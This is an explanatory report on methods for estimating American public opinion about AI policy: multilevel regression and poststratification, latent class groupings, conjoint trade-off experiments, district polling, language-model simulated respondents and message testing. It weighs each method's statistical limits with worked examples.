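Here *c* is a cell, a group of people who share one combination of characteristics, such as college-educated white women aged 30 to 44 in Ohio. The share of that cell in favor is *y*(*c*). Modeling the logit, log(*y*/(1 − *y*)), keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.

The pollster then uses the model to predict support in every cell, including cells with no respondents, and weights the predictions by the census:

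*θ* = Σ *π*(*c*) × *y*(*c*)

In this formula, *π*(*c*) is the share of the area's population in cell *c*, and *θ* is the estimate for the area.

*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) reproduces an analysis of opinion on same-sex marriage in which Kastellec, Lax and Phillips combined five national polls from 2004. Their model used race and sex, age, education, state, region and the poll each answer came from. It also used each state's religious makeup and its vote for John Kerry. State-level facts like these give the model a better baseline than the national average for states with few respondents.

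### Two illustrations

The weighting step is easiest to see with only three cells. In Navigator's October survey, 61% of Republicans, 56% of independents and 74% of Democrats wanted more AI regulation. Take an imaginary district that is 50% Republican, 20% independent and 30% Democratic:

0.50 × 61 + 0.20 × 56 + 0.30 × 74 = 63.9%

This leaves out age, education and everything else about the residents. It also assumes that Republicans in the district think like Republicans nationally.

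A district's partisan makeup has little effect on its MRP estimate when the parties' views are this close. If the same district were 30% Republican and 50% Democratic, the estimate would rise only to 66.5%. On an issue with a 50-point partisan gap, the same change would move the estimate by 10 points.

Estimating states' views from their party mix can even rank the states in the wrong order. In an August 2025 University of Maryland survey, 77% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted companies to disclose how they trained decision-making AI if the government asked. Weighting by party would therefore give slightly higher support in very red states than in very blue ones, but support was 70% in very red states and 77% in very blue ones. The difference may be partly chance, since each group of states is only a fraction of the sample.

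The pooling step decides how far to trust a small local sample. Suppose 20 respondents in a state favor a policy by 80%, national support is 66%, and true support varies between states with a standard deviation of 5 points. The sampling error of the 20 interviews, also as a standard deviation, is √(0.66 × 0.34/20), or 10.6 points. The state's own figure then gets this weight:

*w* = 5²/(5² + 10.6²) = 0.18

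The estimate is 0.18 × 80 + 0.82 × 66, or about 68.5%. With 200 respondents at 80%, the weight would be 0.69 and the estimate nearly 76%.

This second illustration leaves out the state's characteristics, which a real model would use to set a better starting point than 66%. It also treats the 5-point spread as known, although the pollster has to estimate it from the same survey. Even with these simplifications, the 68.5% estimate has a margin of error of about 9 points.

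### Party and the census

The census does not ask people their party, which is a problem for researchers studying partisan issues. Marbach (2026) explains in *Bounding MrP* that they often predict party from age, gender and education using another survey, then add the predictions to the census counts. Because of privacy rules, census agencies also publish only a few characteristics together for small areas. A researcher may know how many women and how many graduates live in a county, but not how many of the women are graduates.

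Researchers usually fill these gaps by assuming that the characteristics are unrelated, or related in the same way everywhere. Marbach instead calculates the lowest and highest estimates that the published tables allow. In an invented example, half of a district's voters are women, and half are Republicans while the other half are Democrats. Support for a policy is 52% among Republican men, 70% among Republican women, 73% among Democratic men and 75% among Democratic women. If *x* is the share of all voters who are Republican women, support in the district is 63.5 + 16*x* percent. Since *x* can range from 0 to 0.5, support can range from 63.5% to 71.5%. Assuming that sex and party are unrelated gives a single estimate of 67.5%, which doesn't show this 8-point range.

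In Swiss referendums, Marbach's ranges were narrow enough to separate areas of higher and lower support. That is encouraging, but the Swiss estimates could be checked against actual votes. American districts have seldom voted on AI policy, so a bad estimate can go unnoticed for longer.

Marbach also points out that political scientists usually ignore the uncertainty in their reconstructed census counts, so the intervals they publish are too narrow. Much of the detail in a map of support for AI regulation across all 435 districts may therefore not be real. Before using such a map, a strategist should ask how many people the pollster interviewed in each district and how much the estimates change under a different model.

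Goplerud and Auslen (2025), in *Multivariate MRP*, used MRP to estimate opinion by party and found that adding each area's earlier levels of party identification considerably improved the estimates. Those levels can go out of date, particularly when a record share of Americans call themselves independents.

### Local causes and old surveys

*How our local polling data is calculated*, by the British civic technology group mySociety, describes MRP as adjusting a national result for "the kind of people in this area." MRP's main weakness follows from this approach, because a model that uses only people's age, education and past votes will miss unusual views they hold because of something that happened in their town.

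The mill in Jay, Maine, for example, closed in 2023, and the town had trouble reusing the site, so it approved a data center there. Clark and colleagues report that Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium because it had no exemption for the project. A model would give Jay roughly the same estimate as any other small Maine town with similar residents, including one whose residents had just learned of an unwanted data center.

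Local causes may matter less than the protests suggest. Fortune (2026) reported a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners in which only 8% of people who opposed data centers lived near one. This shows that opposition has spread well beyond the affected towns, but we would also need to know how many supporters live near a data center to tell whether living nearby makes a difference. In an experiment described in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people judged landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants on their own merits, but judged data centers by what they thought of the AI industry. If that is right, a national model should capture a good part of the opposition.

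Pollsters can add local facts to the model. America Is All In's *Americans receptive to local data centers powered by clean energy* used data from the news outlet Heatmap to distinguish people living near existing, planned and disputed sites. Brookings, a think tank, has compared counties' exposure to AI at work with their 2024 votes, and the exposure figures could be another predictor. But pollsters have to think of a local cause before they can add it, and the data will not include a project announced last week.

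Old surveys cause a different error. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new data centers nearby has risen 12 points since a survey in February and March, to 61%. An MRP estimate from the earlier survey would now understate opposition by about 12 points in the average district, even with accurate census counts.

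Even a correct estimate of a place's opinion may not predict its policies. Clark and colleagues found similar support in Texas and Michigan for a state ban on data centers, yet 12 Michigan counties had banned them and only one Texas county had.

### Sorting people by their answers

A strategist who wants to know what kinds of people disagree about AI can ignore party at first and look for common patterns of answers. Cluster analysis treats each person's answers as a point in space and groups points that lie close together. Latent class analysis, the hidden-group method that Magistro used to study beliefs about jobs, gives the probability of a set of answers as:

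Σ *g*(*k*) × Π *r*(*j*, *k*)

Here *g*(*k*) is the share of people in group *k*, and *r*(*j*, *k*) is the probability that someone in that group gives the observed answer to question *j*. The formula multiplies these probabilities across questions within each group, then adds the results across groups.

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied this method to 5,255 American adults whom Pew had surveyed in August 2024. They used nine questions, six of them about particular worries such as privacy and job loss, and settled on four groups:

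| Group | Share | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about most harms; most want more regulation |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about nearly everything; most distrust AI |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned"; often unsure about regulation |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Widely spread answers; the most excited about AI |

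Researchers often choose the number of groups using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards good fit and penalizes complexity. It equals −2 times the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, plus the number of parameters times the natural logarithm of the sample size, and lower is better. In this study, each extra group added 31 parameters, which raised the penalty by about 266 points (31 × ln 5,255).

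The BIC kept falling up to seven groups, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried. They chose four because the improvement was shrinking, from 1,128 points for the fourth group to 686 for the fifth, and because the five-group version included a group with only 1.5% of the sample. These reasons are sensible, but they involve judgment.

Three of the four groups also look like points on a single scale, from "somewhat" to "very" to "extremely" concerned. Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups differ in kind, but their model assumes that people within a group answer each question independently, and 26 of the 36 pairs of questions violated that assumption. A simple score for overall concern might serve a campaign nearly as well as the four groups.

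The results are more persuasive about party. Party, age, sex, race, education and the other background variables together barely predicted which group a person belonged to (pseudo-R² of 0.025, where zero means no improvement over guessing from the group sizes). Republicans had slightly higher odds than Democrats of being in Extreme Alarm rather than Concerned Pragmatists. The survey was done before Republicans became the less worried party, so that link has probably weakened or reversed. Because background predicts so little, a campaign cannot find the most alarmed voters by searching a voter file for age and party.

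Researchers can test whether groups are stable by repeating the analysis with a question removed, a different starting point or a new sample. If the groups change size or character, they are probably a product of the method. Rafe and colleagues got the same solution from up to 1,000 random starts. Leaving out one question changed a group's share by as much as 8.5 points. This was within their 10-point limit, but that limit was generous for a model whose smallest group had a 10.6% share. They did not repeat the analysis on a second sample.

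Different studies also find different numbers of groups. YouGov's *How do Americans actually feel about AI?* sorted Americans into three groups. *The UK AI Compass* (2026), based on 2,911 British adults, found six. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used 20 for the United States and four European countries. These studies asked different questions, so their numbers need not match, and finding six groups in one survey does not show that there are exactly six kinds of voter on AI.

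Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to place themselves between the two statements in each of 15 opposing pairs. They combined overlapping answers into a smaller set of scores, fitted a cluster model and used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose 20 groups. They singled out five for their worry about AI and willingness to take civic action. The survey had about 2,000 respondents per country, so the average group has only about 100 Americans and a margin of error near 10 points. Choosing the most promising five of 20 also favors groups that looked unusually active by chance, so an organizer should expect somewhat less from them than the survey suggests.

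Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* reports that its six groups predict policy views and voting better than any single demographic characteristic. Predicting votes is a harder test than predicting policy views, because Diffusion sorted people partly by how worried they were about AI and whether they thought change was too fast. The groups should therefore predict other opinions about AI.

### What people will trade

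Most people want safety, innovation, low prices and a lead over China, and in an ordinary poll they can ask for all four. In a conjoint experiment, respondents must choose between two policy packages whose features vary at random. With enough choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support for a package.

The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines it as the average effect of one value of a feature compared with another, with the mix of other features held equal. For a feature that can be either safety or innovation, the AMCE is the average of

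Pr(chosen, given safety and the rest) − Pr(chosen, given innovation and the rest)

over all combinations of "the rest," which covers the package's other features and those of its rival.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, each person saw nine pairs of AI proposals, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Proposals aimed at safety had a 12-point advantage, about four times the effect of either other feature. The 2,012 Americans preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. An American advocate could therefore probably give up an international clause to save a safety rule without losing much public support.

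The 12-point effect understates how often safety won when the two proposals had different aims. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the other 57%, safety must have won by about 21 points (12/0.57), or roughly 60% to 40%.

An average marginal component effect (AMCE) reflects how strongly people feel as well as which option they prefer, so it does not measure what most people prefer. Suppose 70% of a party mildly prefer national rules and choose them 60% of the time, while 30% insist on international rules and always choose those. International rules would win 58% of direct contests (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40), and a strategist who read that result as a majority view would wrongly conclude that most of the party prefers them.

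Lundgren and Tallberg placed people on a left-right scale using three questions about economics and the role of government, and did not test a Republican bargain against a Democratic one. Their proposals also did not specify a cost or an effect on competition with China. A study meant to inform a real negotiation should include in its packages what the other side is likely to demand, such as preemption of state laws in return for a federal safety standard, and should sample enough people from each party to analyze them separately.

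*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* reports a German experiment that more closely resembles a real bargain over data centers. Reminding people about digital sovereignty, meaning national control over digital infrastructure, barely raised support for building more data centers, but support varied substantially with the details of the proposal. Americans may weigh those details differently.

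A simpler method is to add a drawback to an ordinary question. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey for the AI policy group Fathom in which 2,036 people rated 20 principles, then considered drawbacks such as higher taxes or legal risks for companies. Child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards still ranked highest in both parties. This method shows which goals people still favor after hearing about a drawback, but without randomly varied packages it cannot measure how much of one goal they would give up for another.

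### Polling battlegrounds directly

Interviewing people in the district avoids most of the assumptions behind MRP and can pick up a local cause that nobody thought to model. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts in May and June 2026 (*Common Ground 2026*, 2026). Support for a federal agency to oversee AI ranged from 75% to 83% across these places, compared with 80% nationally. Among Republicans it ranged from 66% to 85%.

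The districts may not differ at all in their support for a federal AI agency. If support were exactly 80% in all 28 districts, samples of 400 would still produce, by chance, the spread of about 8 points between the highest and lowest that the program found. Each sample included far fewer Republicans, perhaps 150, so chance could also produce about 13 of the 19 points between the highest and lowest Republican figures, and more after weighting. A candidate could therefore have learned almost as much about support for the agency from a national poll as from the district polls.

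The same caution applies to rankings of states. *AI across America* (2025), from the university group CHIP50, surveyed nearly 21,000 people in all 50 states. Northeastern University's *Half of US adults now use AI* reports that people in Missouri and Washington worried most about too little regulation, while those in New York and Tennessee worried most about government overreach. These results don't follow the usual red-blue pattern. But with an average of 420 people per state, chance alone would produce a gap of about 11 percentage points between the top and bottom states on a question that divided the public evenly.

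| Survey | Places | Interviews in each | Margin of error in one place, before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 50 states, from one national sample | about 44 on average | 15 points |
| CHIP50 | 50 states | about 420 on average | 5 points |
| Program for Public Consultation | 28 House districts | at least 400 | up to 5 points |
| Program for Public Consultation | 11 states | at least 600 | up to 4 points |
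| AI Policy Institute | 10 House districts | 248 to 300 | about 6 points |

Some "battleground" results apply only to a group of districts combined. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that 81% of voters in ten toss-up House districts wanted guardrails on AI and 8% wanted no regulation, with a margin of error of 2.4 points for the pooled sample. With the same weighting, the margin in any one district would be 7 or 8 points. Detailed tables from the AI Policy Institute (2026) show that 65% of the sample in Michigan's 7th district were women, which suggests that the Institute balanced the pooled sample and not each district. The pooled result may be sound, but a candidate in Michigan's 7th should not rely on the figures for that district.

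Direct polling is also expensive, and good samples are hard to find in a small area. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) shows that the program had interviewed nearly 40,000 people in two rounds by October, and that its state and district surveys relied entirely on opt-in panels. A state university that repeats its poll can at least track changes in one place. NHPR's *Concern about AI is growing among NH residents* (2026) reports that the share of New Hampshire workers using AI at work rose from 44% in October 2025 to 59% in May 2026.

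Local interviews do not correct for how a pollster asks the question. The Program for Public Consultation, which informs people about a proposal before asking for their decision, found that 79% of Republicans nationally supported the AI agency. In Navigator's survey, 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. The 18-point difference is more than twice the overall spread across the battlegrounds.

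Advocacy groups can use a single-district poll to pressure one legislator. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for stricter technology laws, found that 56% of respondents in California Republican Jay Obernolte's district opposed his "efforts to weaken" the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. It also found that 63% in Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan's district opposed similar efforts by her. Obernolte and Trahan would presumably describe their aim as a single national standard, and their constituents might well respond differently to a question worded that way. An opponent planning to use either figure in a campaign should test that wording first.

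## Simulating voters with language models

A regression model can only estimate local opinion on a question that a pollster has already put to real people. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will answer any question immediately and for very little money. A simulated respondent is a language model told to answer survey questions as a person of a given description would. Researchers generate these answers deliberately, unlike the fake answers that can slip into real online surveys.

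### The procedure

*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), a report for Verasight, uses a typical method. Morris took 1,500 respondents from a June 2025 poll and wrote a short description of each, giving their age, sex, race, education, income, state, ideology and party. Morris gave the model one description at a time, with a poll question and the possible answers, and told it to choose the answer that person would most likely give. Morris then weighted the simulated answers exactly like the real ones and compared the two sets.

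The weighting works like the last step of MRP, with simulated answers in place of a regression's predictions. Argyle, Busby and colleagues proposed this correction in *Out of One, Many* (2022) because language models learn from text by internet users, who are not a representative sample of voters. Weighting corrects the mix of people but not errors in their simulated answers. If the model's estimate for Republicans is off by 10 points, even perfect census counts won't reduce that error.

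Researchers can also give the model more than a demographic description. One way is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on real survey answers. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes work by Kim and Lee, who fine-tuned models on repeated surveys and used them to fill in answers the surveys had not collected. The most expensive method is to interview people at length, put each transcript in the prompt and have the model answer as that person.

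### Early results

Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, on profiles of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They had it complete a sentence about which presidential candidate each person had voted for. The model's choice matched the participant's in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, although its training text ended in 2019.

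Those profiles included party and ideology, which nearly determine how most Americans vote. The simulated votes matched the real ones 97% of the time for strong partisans, but only 53% of the time in 2020 for independents who leaned toward neither party, which is barely better than chance. The method therefore worked worst on the voters a campaign would most like to understand. Its accuracy on presidential votes is also weak evidence that it can predict opinions on AI, which are much less closely tied to party.

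*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew survey questions, on a wider range of subjects, with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. When the prompt didn't describe a person, the models differed from the public on most topics about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's.

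In 2023, ChatGPT was used to simulate 7,530 participants in an election survey. Its average ratings of parties and social groups were close to the real ones, but its ratings varied much less from person to person. Because of this, a researcher using the simulated data to plan a study of whether partisans had grown more hostile since 2012 would have concluded that 33 people were enough, when the real data called for about 300.

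Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, replaced the short description with a two-hour interview. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions, and a model then answered questions from the General Social Survey in the role of each participant. The participants answered the questions themselves twice, two weeks apart, because people do not always give the same answer. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study in which simulated adults evaluate Canada's national AI strategy, reports that the model's answers in the 2024 study matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own.

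Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added other methods:

| Source of the answer | Matched the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with a demographic description | 60.4% |
| Model with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with both | 72.8% |
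| Smaller model with both, fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic description gained only about 1 point over giving everyone the most common answer. A score like 85% is also less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% (59.3% accuracy divided by people's 79.5% consistency with their own answers). Interviews do improve accuracy, and they don't need to be long. Accuracy fell only to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript. But the interviews date from before Republicans became the less worried party on AI, so a strategist would need new ones.

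### How many real people is a model worth?

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, put sixteen models on a scale that a campaign can compare with the price of interviews. They mostly skipped the imaginary people and asked for the percentages directly, since simulating individuals brought no consistent improvement. A model is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error is the same as that of a random sample of *r* people:

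*r* = *V*/*G*

*G* is the model's mean squared error, summed over the answer options, and *V* is the variance of one random person's answer, summed the same way. On a question that splits 60% to 40%, *V* is 0.48.

The researchers tested the models on 250 questions that pollsters fielded in October and early November 2026, after the models' training. Depending on the model, the predictions were as accurate as a poll of between 7 and 49 randomly chosen respondents. Even the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, would typically miss a 60–40 split by about 7 points (√(0.24/49)).

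Results for the parties were worse. The GPT and Claude models were as informative as polling 8 to 35 members of the party. Assuming that each party agreed with the country as a whole was as informative as polling 11 members, and two of the eleven models did worse.

The models predicted party breakdowns much better when the prompt included the real result for the whole public, with accuracy rising to the equivalent of a sample of between 24 and 128 respondents. A model's errors about a party and about the public tend to run in the same direction, so knowing the real total helps correct much of the error. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of all adults and 62% of Republicans support a rule, and a poll finds that 66% of all adults do. Subtracting the same 4 points from the Republican estimate gives 58%. A campaign with only the overall result from someone else's poll could get a useful first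 estimate of the party breakdown this way.

Combining models barely helped. On the new polls, all sixteen together were as useful as 50 respondents, compared with 49 for the best model alone. On older surveys, when the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. A consultant therefore learns little more from several chatbots that agree than from one.

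A recent poll is more informative than any of the models. When a weekly Economist/YouGov survey repeated a question within five weeks, the earlier result was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents, compared with 86 for the best model.

Verasight has published more negative results. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports errors of 6.6 points for the whole public, 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with simulation. But its figures fit those of Bang and colleagues fairly well, since a model as accurate as a sample of 8 to 35 respondents would miss a 60–40 split within a party by roughly 7 to 14 points on average. The two groups disagree more about which uses can tolerate such errors than about how large the errors are.

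Researchers also differ over whether better models will help. Morris, Leff and Enns found in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* that moving to GPT-5 and adding information about turnout and attitudes did not reliably improve accuracy. However, Bang and colleagues compared sixteen models and found that larger and more expensive ones consistently scored higher. One upgrade without a reliable gain is weak evidence against that pattern, although the best scores are still low.

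### Known errors and how to find them

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), three of the same researchers, tested whether simulated partisans resemble real ones in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three models the profiles of participants in three American surveys. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, while opinions within each party had only 41% to 91% of their real spread. A strategist can detect both errors by comparing the simulation's party averages and standard deviations with those of a real survey. If a model exaggerated Navigator's 13-point gap on AI regulation to the same degree, the strategist would see a gap of 18 to 29 points and might mistake a modest difference for a deep divide.

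Raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes its answers more random, is an easy way to get more variety. But real people who depart from their party's line mostly do so again when asked later. With one model, this and similar fixes left simulated people only 33% to 59% as consistent as real participants who answered ten days apart. Asking each simulated person twice reveals this inconsistency. Bang, Kim and Min instead gave each one lasting departures from the party line, such as being somewhat more liberal on taxes than most people with similar politics. This worked better, but they still used real party results to calibrate the answers, so their method still requires a poll.

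Human strategists exaggerate party differences too, but asking a model may not correct the error. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested exaggerated the parties' positions more than human guessers did. In Verasight's digital twins test, however, the model pulled every group toward an even split. A strategist therefore can't fix simulated results by shrinking every party gap by a standard amount.

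Prompt wording is another source of error. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the results were severely sensitive to wording. Changes that seem sensible can also make a simulation less accurate. When Morris added 50 real people's profiles and answers to the prompt, the average error rose from 4 points to 6. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that a prompt can predict more individuals' answers correctly while making the overall distribution less accurate.

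The best models of late 2026 are less sensitive to wording. When the request in the sixteen-model study was reworded, Claude Fable 5.2's errors stayed nearly the same (a correlation of 0.94), though a smaller Claude model's changed more (0.82). Researchers can check how much wording matters by writing several versions of the prompt in advance and reporting the whole range of results. They should also record the model version, since ChatGPT gave noticeably different answers to the same prompt in April and July 2023.

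A model may also repeat published results from its training text. On 21 questions from the widely cited General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, but on six other survey programs it was worth between 13 and 79. Bang and colleagues suspect memorization. A vendor's demonstration on famous old polls could therefore look impressive even if the model is useless for predicting new ones. Comparing the model's accuracy on similar questions from before and after its training ended would test for this.

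Simulated respondents also express opinions more often than real ones do. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* cites a comparison in which 16% of real respondents chose "not sure" but only 4% of simulated ones did. This matters for simulating opinion on AI because many Republicans have no settled view of Trump's AI policy, and a campaign would want to find them before its opponents do.

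### Why AI risk is a hard case

None of these tests gives separate results for Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI risk. There are good reasons to expect models to do worse at simulating these views than at simulating political opinions in general.

The partisan gap in concern about AI reversed between 2023 and 2026, so a model that reproduced the 2023 pattern would get the direction of the gap wrong and miss its size by roughly 25 points. Bang and colleagues asked the models in their test for their training cutoffs. The GPT models gave dates from June 2024 to August 2025, and the Claude models gave June 2026, which is still before Trump objected to a slowdown.

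A model could also get the direction of the partisan gap right by luck. Democrats usually favor regulation, so a model relying on stereotypes would guess that they worry more about AI. That guess was wrong in 2023 but right in 2026. Matching one poll from October 2026 would therefore not show that the model had picked up the change in opinion, so a test needs to include questions on which the parties agree or Republicans are more worried.

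Public opinion on many AI proposals is also unsettled and doesn't follow party lines closely. Morris tested simulated voters on a similar issue, whether to limit cities' power over zoning so that developers could build more homes. Among real people, 28% wanted the limits, 43% wanted to leave zoning alone and 29% didn't know. Among simulated voters, the figures were 59%, 41% and 0%, reversing the result. Morris used GPT-4o mini, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026, but even a much better model has little data to learn from when a dispute has only just begun.

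Putting recent poll results in the prompt helps if they come from the same survey. When Claude Fable 5.2 was given the real results for half the questions in a weekly poll, its predictions for the other half were as accurate as a poll of about 50 respondents, up from 31. Results from other pollsters in the same week barely helped, so adding published AI polls to the prompt can't replace surveying people.

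A campaign with little money would do better to interview a few people about everything and use the model to supplement their answers. If *n* people give an average answer *x* and a model worth *r* respondents predicts *c*, the best combined estimate is:

(*nx* + *rc*)/(*n* + *r*)

If 50 interviews give 60% and a model worth 31 respondents predicts 70%, the weighted average is 63.8%, and that estimate is worth 81 respondents. Bang and colleagues found that asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the other half, which takes the same amount of interviewing, was worth only 72. These figures come from general political polls, so a campaign should probably give the model less weight on AI questions until it has tested the model on them.

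### What the climate study supports

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, used language models for the harder task of estimating what people believe others think. Their data came from a 2021–2022 survey that asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and how many others in their country they thought would. On average, people underestimated the share who would by 29 percentage points.

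The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, missed the public's guess by about 5 points in the average country, no better than an ordinary regression. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by nearly 15. Claude's error was 7.6 points when the prompt contained only the country's name, and 5.4 when it also contained the real share of people willing to pay.

This gives AI campaigners a limited use for the method. If a good poll shows that most people support an AI rule, but nobody has asked how much support people think it has, a language model could provide a first guess. That would help an advocate decide whether to pay for a survey of perceptions. A regression could not produce this guess without perception data to fit it to.

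The study does not justify simulating what Republicans think about AI, or what they think Democrats think, because it covered whole countries and an issue people had argued about for decades. It is also unclear how Claude produced its answers, since its error rose by only 0.8 points when the researchers gave it the wrong willingness figures. Claude did best on the global test, but on 24 American climate policies it was off by 8.3 points and Llama 4 Maverick by 3.7, so a strategist relying on the global results would have chosen the less accurate model for those policies.

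Partisans' views of each other are probably harder to simulate. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce what Democrats and Republicans believe about the other side's willingness to subvert democracy. One method using simulated agents closely matched the average gap between people's views of their own party and the other party, but overstated the strength of partisan bias by more than 50%.

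### Testing a simulation before using it

A strategist who wants to rely on simulated respondents for AI policy could test them as follows:

1. Choose the model version and prompt, and decide how large an error would be acceptable, before looking at any results.
2. Collect at least 50 AI questions that pollsters fielded after the model's training ended, and turn off its web search. A handful is too few, because the worst tenth of questions caused half of the best model's squared error in the sixteen-model study.
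3. Score Democrats, Republicans and independents separately, and count how often the model gets the direction of the partisan gap right.
4. Compare the model with two simple guesses: that each party agrees with the public as a whole, and that nothing has changed since the last poll.
5. Repeat the test with different wordings, and check the spread of answers and the share of "don't knows."

Bang and colleagues set a good example by freezing their methods after development and then running them once on 126 questions from two later polls. Their main findings held, although the best model was only as informative as 33 respondents.

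Simple guesses are especially hard to beat on questions about AI. On Navigator's October question about regulation, a guess that both parties matched the public would have been off by only 8 points for Democrats and 5 for Republicans. A model with the errors from Verasight's digital twins test would have done considerably worse. Polls have errors too, so a model that comes within 2 or 3 points of a sample of 330 Republicans may be as accurate as the test can measure.

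A passing result applies only to the kind of question tested and the time of the test. A strategist should test the model again after a new version comes out, or after an event such as Trump's statement against a slowdown.

Until a model passes, pollsters can still use it for drafting and piloting. They can test a draft questionnaire on simulated respondents to find confusing wording or missing answers, or ask the model for objections a Republican might raise and then ask real Republicans about those objections. But pollsters should not use simulated respondents to decide how many real people a study needs. In five experiments, Park and colleagues found that models given demographic descriptions overstated effect sizes by a median factor of 8.2. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a study planned around an effect overstated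 by that factor would have about one sixty-seventh of the participants it needed.

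## Testing messages on people of both parties

A campaign may know what Republicans and Democrats think about AI and still not know which argument would change their minds. Most campaigns let experienced staff and consultants choose the argument, but there is good evidence that experience doesn't help them much to choose well.

### Can professionals pick the persuasive message?

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues in a large survey experiment. They then asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages had worked. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers corrected for this, the professionals' predictions were not meaningfully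 better than the public's. Highly experienced professionals and self-described experts on an issue did no better than their colleagues.

According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, 65% of the professionals had worked in politics for more than a decade and 91% had helped develop political messages. But 72% were Democrats and only 11% were Republicans, so the study is weaker evidence about Republican consultants. The experiment also collected only about 390 responses per message, so the measured effects were noisy. This noise lowers everyone's score and could hide a small advantage for professionals.

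Nobody appears to have repeated the study directly, but related research is more favorable to experts. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, though all three groups overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* found that practitioners were better at spotting the most effective interventions and academics at spotting the least effective. Forecasters may do better when the options differ a lot, and the effects of political messages a few sentences long may be too similar to tell apart in advance.

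*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed campaigns' own tests of 617 full advertisements and also found it difficult to tell in advance which would persuade. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent, but both suggest that campaigns should test messages before paying to spread them.

### Dial tests and randomized tests

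In a dial test, a small group of people listen to a script or watch a video, each turning a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Software averages the readings moment by moment and draws a line for each subgroup, such as conservative women. A moderator can then ask people why the line fell at a particular sentence.

Dial testing is a good way to find a phrase that confuses people or a point where two groups react differently. It does not show whether anyone changed their mind. Someone who already wants an emergency off switch for AI will turn the dial up when he hears one proposed, and an uncomfortable argument might persuade people even as their ratings fall. Everyone also hears the script in the same order, so the reaction to one passage depends on what came before it.

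A randomized message test measures persuasion directly. It works like a party cue experiment, except that each group reads a different message and a control group reads none, or reads about something unrelated. If 66% of the control group and 70% of a message group support a rule, the message's estimated effect is 4 percentage points. The test gives little idea of why a message worked, and it can only compare messages already written.

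Detecting small effects requires large samples. With 500 Republicans in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 4,800 Republicans per group, and as many Democrats if the campaign wants the same precision for them.

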